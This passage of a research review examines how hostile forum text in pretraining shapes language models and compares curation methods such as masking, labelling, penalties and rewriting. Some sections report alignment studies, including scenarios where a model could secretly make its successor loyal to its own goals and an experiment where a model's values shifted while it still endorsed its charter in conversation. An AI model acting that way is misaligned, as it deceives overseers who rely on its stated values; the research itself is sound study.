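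The match between the models' views and their pretraining corpora does not establish that the data caused those views. The four corpora also correlate with each other at an average of 0.96, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. The corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues and differed mainly in how strongly. Differences in filtering therefore seem to have had little effect on political direction, although none of the four is an unfiltered crawl.

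### Training on junk posts from Twitter

Low-grade social text might also damage a model without being especially hostile. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested this with posts from Twitter, now called X. They defined junk in two ways:

- **By popularity and length.** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions at all.
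- **By content.** OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained things like conspiracy theories, clickbait or empty boasting. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Xing and colleagues trained four small assistant models further on 1.22 million tokens of either junk or comparison posts, making three passes through the text. They then briefly instruction-tuned each model, which trains it to follow requests. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive of the four. Higher is better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.

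| Test | Before training | Long, unpopular posts | Short, popular posts | Good content | Junk content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Finding information in long documents | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy score on TRAIT | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |

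The losses in reasoning are fairly convincing, because short, popular posts lowered the science score more than the comparison posts did in all four models, though the gap was 15 points in one model and only 4 to 7 in the others. Much of the damage came from a change in how the models answered. In most of its wrong answers, Llama gave no reasoning before choosing an option, which is plausible behavior for a model just trained on thousands of very short posts.

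The personality results are much less reliable. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the long, unpopular comparison posts, so junk doesn't explain much of the rise seen after training on the short, popular ones. The three Qwen models scored only 0.8 to 7.8 points higher after training on junk than after training on the comparison posts. Qwen3 4B's score fell from 21.5 before this training to 2.1 after training on junk.

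The study also provides little evidence about hostility, because average toxicity scores were very low for both the short, popular posts (0.052) and the comparison posts (0.031). The study is better evidence about training a model only on fragments, which would be closer to training on a forum's one-line replies without the long posts around them.

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model with up to 50,000 instruction examples, ten times as many as in the main experiment. The table shows how much the model still differed from the original afterward.

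| Test | Points worse after junk | Points worse after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long documents | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Further training on clean web text helped less than the instruction examples did. The researchers conclude that the damage is deeply rooted, but their repair used only about 6 million tokens, which is small by the standards of real post-training. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion in the first part of their post-training. The damage also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. Lowering it to a tenth of its usual value prevented most of the decline.

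### The case of GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan is the best-known model trained on hostile forum text. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made it in 2022 by further training the open model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board. According to The Next Web, the training data contained over 134.5 million posts spanning three and a half years. Kilcher kept the thread structure, so the model learned to reply as well as to post.

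Kilcher then used bots running the model to post on the board. *Automated Trolling*, a case study of the project, quotes Kilcher as saying that the model captured the board's trolling, nihilism and "deep distrust of any information whatsoever".

This shows that a model can take on a forum's manner when the last stage of training uses only that forum's posts. It does not show what the same posts would do as a small part of a large corpus. Kilcher personally judged the model's character and did not train a second copy of GPT-J on a civil forum for comparison. The model also had no later training to improve its behaviour. In experiments by Li and colleagues, after preference training, models with 10% 4chan text in their pretraining data were less toxic than a model without it.

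Kilcher also claimed that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful. His evidence was its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. The Gradient describes GPT-4chan as slightly outperforming other models on this test. Fortune (2022) reports that Kilcher admitted the result might reflect shortcomings in the test. A model that has learned to reject claims of all kinds could reject many misconceptions without having learned any more facts.

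### Text about how AI behaves

The study by Tice and colleagues is better controlled than any of these, because they trained models from scratch and changed only the text about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the base model's bad choices far more than removing most discussion of AI did.

The choices came from 4,174 invented situations based on writing about AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers wrote no training documents for 1,503 of the situations, to check whether the effects carried over. In those situations, the documents about good behaviour lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but documents about bad behaviour, spread through all of pretraining, made no difference.

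Tice and colleagues also used TRAIT to measure three "dark" traits, which are psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). The filtered base model scored higher on these than the unfiltered one. The researchers think this is because its training data contained so little about AI that it learned no clear pattern for how an AI system should answer, which moved its scores towards the 50% expected from guessing. The documents about good behaviour lowered the scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and other personality traits hardly changed.

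Filtering added little once the good examples were in the corpus. With both filtering and good examples, the base model chose badly 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the good examples alone. After post-training, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 7% with both and 9% with the good examples alone. The filter's blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including many ordinary technical documents, which is a lot for such a small gain.

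This evidence applies to hostile forum text only by analogy. Tice and colleagues changed the text about AI systems in the corpus, then tested the model with questions addressed to an AI. An insult in a thread about rents doesn't describe how an AI behaves, so it would have a similar effect only if the model carried the posters' hostility into its own role as an assistant.

There is some reason to doubt that hostile forum text easily makes an assistant hostile. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a theory that a model learns many personas in pretraining and that post-training draws out one of them as the assistant. If so, a model could learn an abusive persona from hostile threads without the assistant becoming abusive. Tice and colleagues also found that adding stories about virtuous AI characters worked much less well than adding documents about the kinds of situation in the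 test. If stories about good AI carry over poorly to the assistant's behavior, arguments between people may carry over even less.

Kumar and colleagues' experiment is a closer match in one respect, because its documents described people. They trained Qwen3-32B on sets of invented reports, news articles and forum threads that differed only in the motives they gave AI users. The model trained on the exploitative version suspected bad intent behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions, and had the highest dark-trait scores. But its training documents presented exploitation as the main reason people use AI, whereas a hostile thread only shows a few people behaving badly.

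### A narrow diet and a small share

Feng and colleagues, Xing and colleagues, and Kilcher all took finished models and trained them further on a narrow range of text. When a developer leaves hostile threads in a corpus, those threads make up a small share of the text and are spread through months of training, so their effect may be much smaller than these results suggest.

The Twitter study gives some support for this. When 20% of the posts were short and popular, Llama scored 71.2 on the science questions and 39.3 for psychopathy, almost the same as with none (72.1 and 39.7). With the content-based definition, mixing in 20% good posts undid the loss in reasoning. However, Kumar and colleagues found that a model's stated beliefs about users began to shift when documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the tokens in its continued training. A small share can therefore have an effect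 if all of it makes the same point.

The effect also depends on when the documents are added. Tice and colleagues added the same kinds of documents at different stages of training, and the table shows how often the models then chose the bad action. The figures after post-training come from tests with the prompt asking for good behaviour.

| Documents added | When and how much | Base model | After post-training |
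|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% | 34% |
| Bad behaviour | 1% of all pretraining | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour | 1% of the last 50 billion tokens | 67% | 42% |
| Bad behaviour | Half of an extra billion tokens at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour | 1% of all pretraining | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour | 1% of the last 50 billion tokens | 6% | 14% |
| Good behaviour | Half of an extra billion tokens at the end | 1% | 9% |

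The late additions changed the base models more than the documents spread through all of pretraining did, despite containing about a tenth as many tokens. The harm from documents about bad behaviour lasted through post-training when they were added late, but a model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better than one never trained on them. Results were similar whether the documents made up 1% or half of the data near the end, so timing seems to have mattered more than concentration.

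The researchers trained each version only once, and a model may respond differently to forum threads. Even so, the pattern suggests that developers should be more careful about hostile text in the last stage of pretraining than in the bulk of the corpus. Continued training on 4chan or Twitter also adds the text late, which is another reason not to use its results to predict the effects of ordinary pretraining.

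### What survives post-training

Most people use models that have been through extensive post-training, but much of the evidence comes from models without it. Feng and colleagues tested models that had not been trained as assistants, and GPT-4chan went online without such training. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same political direction as the post-trained version. But the post-training data leaned the same way as the pretraining data, and more strongly, so we cannot tell how much of the final leaning came from pretraining.

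Tice and colleagues measured these effects most directly. Filtering out discussion of AI lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points in the base model and by 6 points after post-training. The documents about good behaviour kept about two-thirds of their benefit through post-training. Pretraining had its weakest lasting effect on dark traits, the study's closest measure of personality, because post-training removed most of the differences.

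Traces of a trait can remain inside a model that no longer shows it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took the direction for "evil" from the activations of OLMo 3 at different points in pretraining and added it to the activations of the post-trained model. Directions taken from about 3 trillion tokens onwards reliably made that model's answers more evil, as rated by a judge model. Post-training had evidently not erased whatever the directions represent, but this does not mean the model would behave that way without the added direction.

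Even a lesson that survives ordinary post-training can be undone by a small number of contrary examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatching trading ships according to a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

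In conversation, the altered model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who checked its character only by talking to it would have missed the change.

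## Methods that keep the thread and treat only the hostile part

In the invented thread about rent caps, the four plain insults total 40 words. If the two insulting arguments each open with a sentence like "You are an idiot", the hostile wording is 48 of the thread's 2,300 words, or about 2%. A page-level toxicity filter has to keep or delete the whole thread, including the other 98%. Dolma's developers removed only the flagged sentences, but that can leave people replying to words that are no longer there. Other researchers have kept the hostile sentences but changed what the model learns from them, or have reworded the post.

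### Labels on hostile text

In 2023, two groups tried labelling hostile text instead of deleting it so that a developer could later prompt the model for harmless text.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* cuts 15 datasets into samples of 2,000 tokens and scores each one for toxicity with Perspective. It then puts a label in front of most samples that score at least 0.5 and many that score below 0.1. In one version the label is a number, such as "toxicity: 0.5", and in the other it is a sentence, such as "This is a non-toxic post." After training, the method puts the non-toxic label before each prompt.

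The plain sentence worked better. Averaged over four models of 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, it cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 by 61%, compared with 17% for replacing the samples that scored above 0.5 with clean ones. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% and 19.6%. Most of the benefit depended on including the label in the prompt. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller.

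The study also helps answer a question left open by the experiments on C4: whether filtering does harm by removing toxic text or by leaving less text. Models became slightly better at recognising offensive language when the researchers replaced toxic samples with clean ones, but a small model became 8% worse at it when they deleted toxic documents from its data without replacing them. This suggests that the harm comes from having less text, but the deletion removed only 2.5% of the documents, so chance may explain some of the difference.

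This method would probably not affect the rent thread. The thread would fill about one and a half samples. If Perspective scored each sample near the average of its posts, the scores would fall between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers left samples in that range unlabelled.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored each sentence of the training data with Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They then trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from The Pile. Output that started with the "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. Labelling sentences worked much better than labelling whole documents, and labelling from the start worked much better than adding the labels in a later round of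 training.

In the rent thread, "You are an idiot" would get the "bad" marker and the argument after it would get the "good" one. The model could then learn from the whole exchange. Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using the scores, including deleting the worst documents, and found that labelling best balanced low toxicity with general ability. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, reports that penalising the model for predicting hostile sentences worked better than labelling against prompts designed to provoke abuse.

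Labels don't stop the model from learning to write insults, and anyone who can choose the label can ask for toxic text. This is a bigger problem for a company that lets people download the model than for one that controls every prompt.

### Reading an insult without learning to write it

When a model trains on "You are an idiot. A cap helps tenants who already have a lease", it learns to predict "idiot" after "You are an". It also learns to use the insult as context for predicting the argument that follows. Masking keeps the hostile tokens in the text but leaves the model's predictions of them out of its training score, so the model still learns to use the insult as context but isn't trained to produce it. A developer can also penalise the model for predicting those tokens.

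If p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, the three treatments are:

| Treatment of the token | Loss | Direct effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −log p | Raises p |
| Masking | 0 | None |
| Penalty | −log(1 − p) | Lowers p |

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested both alternatives on Reddit text. They took a checkpoint of the open model OLMo 1B from shortly before the end of pretraining and trained it on 4 billion more tokens. About 5% of these (212 million) came from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter.

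Even these documents were mostly not abusive. Dolma's sentence classifier gave a toxicity score above 0.99 to sentences containing 16% of the tokens, and a score below 0.0001 to sentences containing 46%. The researchers masked every sentence above 0.0001 but applied the penalty only to those above 0.99, because penalising the sentences in between made the model slightly worse.

The researchers measured toxic output with Perspective and tested how well a probe trained on each model's activations could tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The original model, which had seen none of the Reddit documents, produced the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxic comments. Ordinary training on the documents made the model's output much more toxic. The masked and penalised models avoided that increase and recognised toxic comments better than the model given ordinary training. The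 pattern was the same after they trained the models to follow instructions.

Unlike the 4chan experiment, the study also included a comparison model trained only on the harmless sentences from Reddit. That model became no better at recognising toxicity, so the other models seem to have learned this skill from the hostile sentences.

Masking did not measurably harm the model's ability to predict ordinary forum writing. On harmless Reddit text, the masked model had a perplexity of 17.14, about the same as the model trained only on harmless sentences (17.19). The penalised model had a perplexity of 17.91, so the penalty seems to have suppressed some of Reddit's ordinary style along with the insults.

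This is fairly good evidence for masking, because Wang and colleagues ran each method three times with different selections of Reddit text. But the model was small, and the experiment covered only the end of its training. None of the toxicity tests required the model to follow an exchange or judge a reply.

The masking cutoff of 0.0001 was also extremely low. Dolma's filters flagged about a third of ordinary web text at 0.0004, so the lower cutoff would probably mask much more of the rent thread than its 48 hostile words. The slangy reply about rents near the station would still be in the model's input, but the model might not learn to write like that. A higher cutoff would avoid this but might train the model on some of the milder insults.

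### What carries over from medicine

Rathi and Radford tested masking more thoroughly, but on medical text. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared masking with removal, which masks each medical token and also replaces it with a placeholder so that the model cannot read it. An unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the largest models trained with removal while using about 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were deleted instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

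Treating small passages has an advantage partly because medical text is spread thinly over many pages, with 77% of documents containing at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half of the tokens in those were not medical. Forum hostility is spread out in much the same way, so the advantage should carry over.

The factor of 7,000 should not carry over to hostile text, because it measures lost knowledge, which matters less for hostility. The better choice between masking and removal may also differ. Removal suited medicine because the goal was to keep the models from learning the subject. Models trained with masking still learned something about it from the surrounding context, and they took fewer tokens to retrain on medicine than models trained with removal. With hostile text, learning from context is useful because a developer usually wants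 the model to understand the insult.

Rathi and Radford also found that masking was about ten times less effective when they started it 40% of the way through training. Randomly changing even a small share of the token labels weakened the filter considerably. Labels for hostility are likely to contain more errors than labels for medicine, because people disagree about what is hostile.

They found that a token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences was only slightly worse than one trained on labels for single tokens. A developer could therefore ask people to mark insulting sentences in forum posts instead of judging every word.

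### Finding harmful tokens by their influence

A toxicity classifier looks for text that people would find rude, but some other text may also make a model more likely to write abuse. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, tried to find such text with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. In simplified form, the score of a token is

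score = (t − h)ᵀ H⁻¹ c.

Here c is the change that training on the token makes to the model's parameters, t is the average change that would make toxic continuations more likely, and h is the same average for harmless continuations. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model's loss is to different parameters. Subtracting h stops common words such as "the" from scoring highly just because training on them helps the model predict all text.

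The method then takes the top-scoring 1% of tokens and adds the token on each side. It works through the documents, starting with those that have the most high-scoring tokens and the highest total scores, and stops when it has chosen 2% of the corpus. Finally, the researchers train a model from scratch with a penalty on the chosen tokens.

They trained models on a billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit, going through the text four times. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter model. The middle column gives the chance that Detoxify rated at least one of 25 continuations as toxic.

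| Treatment | Toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Replace samples containing listed words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Replace samples that Detoxify flags | 35.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO after training | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Influence scores and penalty | 6.5% | 22.2 |

The method produced a very large reduction in toxicity but raised perplexity by 19%. Coalson and colleagues suspect that this increase would shrink with more training data. Applying the method to an already trained model raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and still greatly reduced toxicity.

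Masking looked more promising in a smaller experiment from the same study. In a 410-million-parameter model, ignoring the chosen 2% of tokens lowered the chance of a toxic continuation from 57.5% to about 26% without changing perplexity. Replacing the samples that Detoxify flagged lowered that chance only to 33.4%. The penalty lowered it to about 9%, but a stronger penalty made the models repeat tokens endlessly. This may be because the penalty term keeps falling as a token's probability approaches zero, whereas the one in the Reddit experiment levels off.

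The test favours the method somewhat, because the researchers used Detoxify both to select the toxic examples for calculating the scores and to evaluate the results. A second classifier, designed to detect subtler hostility, also showed a reduction, from 56.3% to 23.0% in the 1-billion-parameter model. In another model, insults remained the most common kind of toxicity measured, at 3.8%. The researchers suggest that the method may penalise words such as "stupid" less strongly.

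Computing time is a bigger problem. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. A 160-million-parameter model with some shortcuts took 7.5 hours, and its scores were nearly as useful for training larger models. At that rate, scoring FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would still take about 112,500 chip-hours. The researchers consider the method impractical for commercial models for now.

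It might also skip the rent thread. The top 1% of tokens and their neighbours can make up as much as 3% of the corpus, so the 2% limit can leave out documents near the bottom of the ranking. A mostly civil thread with a few insults would rank below a page full of abuse.

### Rewriting the hostile passage

Rewriting removes the insult from the training text altogether but tries to keep the rest of the post. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, did this in three steps:

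1. They prompted a language model to rewrite a toxic text without the toxicity.
2. As it wrote, they compared its predictions with those of a small model trained on hate speech, and lowered the scores of the tokens that the small model most favoured by comparison. The more the two models differed, the more tokens they suppressed.
3. They produced several versions and chose the one with the highest value of

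value = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity,

where similarity compares the embeddings of the old and new texts. They set λ to 0.5 in the main experiment. Suppose one version of a post has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.80, and another has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.95. The first scores 0.875 and the second 0.825, so the method chooses the first, although the second is closer to what the person wrote.

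The researchers rewrote a collection of short hateful statements, trained four existing models further on the rewritten text, and tested them with prompts from ToxiGen. For the kinds of hate covered by that text, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 54% to 18% for GPT2-XL and from 59% to 16% for LLaMA2-7B.

The second step accounted for most of the reduction. In a separate test on GPT2-XL, training on text that a model had rewritten from a prompt alone lowered the rate to 48%, and adding the second step lowered it to 26%.

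The trained models wrote less varied and less natural text. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output, which the researchers used to measure fluency, rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and the output's variety of word pairs fell by about half. The model's MMLU score fell from 40.9% to 38.6%.

Shao and colleagues propose the method for pretraining data but tested it by training finished models only on rewritten hate speech. In a real corpus, the rewritten passages would be a tiny share of the text, so both the benefit and the damage could be much smaller. The researchers also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewritten texts and to score the models, which favours the method.

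In the separate tests, the rewritten statements had an average similarity to the originals of about 0.87, but this does not measure whether a rewrite keeps the original argument. The insulting post in the rent thread claims that a cap "hurts everyone still looking, because owners stop letting". A cautious rewriting model might turn this into "a cap may have drawbacks for some renters", which stays on the subject but drops the reason and most of the claim.

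Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone, and they did not have people systematically check the results. They also note that the rewritten texts used a smaller vocabulary, partly because non-standard spellings disappeared. On a forum, those spellings may be part of someone's dialect. If the classifier that selects passages wrongly flags African American English, the rewriting could turn it into standard English, and an audit that counted only deleted pages would miss the change.

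Rewriting also has trouble with intolerance, which Rossini defines by its substance. A faithful rewrite of a demand to take away some group's right to vote still makes the demand, only more politely. The method must either change what the person said or produce intolerant text that toxicity classifiers are more likely to miss. Rewriting works better on insults attached to arguments, because it can remove the insult without changing the argument. But a developer could instead mask the insult there and leave the post in its author's own words.

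### A word list that flags and a classifier that decides

All these methods need a way to find hostile passages, and running a large classifier over a whole crawl takes a lot of compute. *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered text about hazardous biology rather than hostile text, reduced the amount by using a word list only to select documents for closer inspection.

They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged any document containing at least two of them. A classifier based on ModernBERT, a model for analysing text, could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. They compared the results with and without the second stage on the text for the last part of pretraining:

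| Filter | Documents removed |
|---|---|
| Word list alone | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier | 4.96% |

The classifier saved nearly half of the flagged documents from removal. For the main part of pretraining, the developers used the word list alone in both versions, and this removed 8.42% of documents. They estimate that running the classifier took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

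Unlike C4's filter, such a filter would not flag the rent thread, because the careful argument with the word "sex" contains only one listed word. Requiring two words also makes long threads less likely to be flagged. If each of 50 posts has a 2% chance of containing one listed word, the chance that a thread has at least two such posts is 26%, compared with 64% for at least one. If the thread were flagged, the classifier could still keep it.

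But word lists are a worse first stage for hostility than for biology, because many of the personal attacks on ChangeMyView used ordinary words, while it is hard to write about viruses without technical terms. A word list would also save less than it appears to, because it flags long pages more often, as C4's did.

The second stage in *Deep Ignorance* also keeps or deletes whole documents, so it does not remove an insult while keeping the argument around it. A developer could instead use it to choose pages for masking or rewriting, but none of these studies tried that.

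### How the methods compare

The table shows what each method does to the two posts in the rent thread that contain both an insult and a reason, if the method correctly identifies the insult.

| Method | What happens to the argument | What the model learns about the insult | Main extra cost | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label on each sentence | Stays as written | To write it after a "bad" label | Scoring every sentence | The Pile |
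| Masking | Stays as written | To read it | Scoring every sentence | Reddit documents, medical text |
| Penalty | Stays as written | To read it and avoid writing it | Scoring every sentence | Reddit documents |
| Influence scores and penalty | Stays as written | To read it and avoid writing it | At least 7.5 chip-hours per billion tokens | Pages linked from Reddit |
| Rewriting | Stays, but may become weaker | Nothing | Writing several versions of each flagged passage | Short hateful statements |
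| Word list, then classifier | Stays or goes with the whole page | To write it, if the page stays | Running a classifier on flagged pages | Text about biology |

Masking has the best evidence for forums. It is the only method in the table that researchers have tested on hostile Reddit text without finding harm to ordinary Reddit writing, and two studies of other material also support treating small passages. Two separate studies and Maini and colleagues' later work on harmful text support using labels, but labels are easier to misuse. The influence method reduced toxicity the most relative to its alternatives, but it needed the most computation per token scored. Rewriting forum text has the weakest evidence because its main experiment involved neither arguments nor ordinary pretraining.

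None of these methods removes the bias in toxicity classifiers, but the harm from a mistake depends on the method. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless post in African American English, a page filter deletes it. With masking, the model still reads the post but does not learn to write the dialect from it. With a penalty, the model learns to avoid the dialect, which could be worse than never seeing the post. The penalised model had higher perplexity on harmless Reddit text, which suggests that this risk is real, although the researchers did not measure dialects separately.

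The methods also leave the apartment advertisement in place, because it is polite. A developer could mask spam the same way as insults, but would need a different classifier to find it.

Researchers have not yet tested how any of these methods affects what a model might learn from a whole thread. A suitable experiment would train separate models on the same threads with the insults deleted, masked, rewritten or left alone, then test how well each model distinguishes replies that answer an objection from replies that only change the subject.
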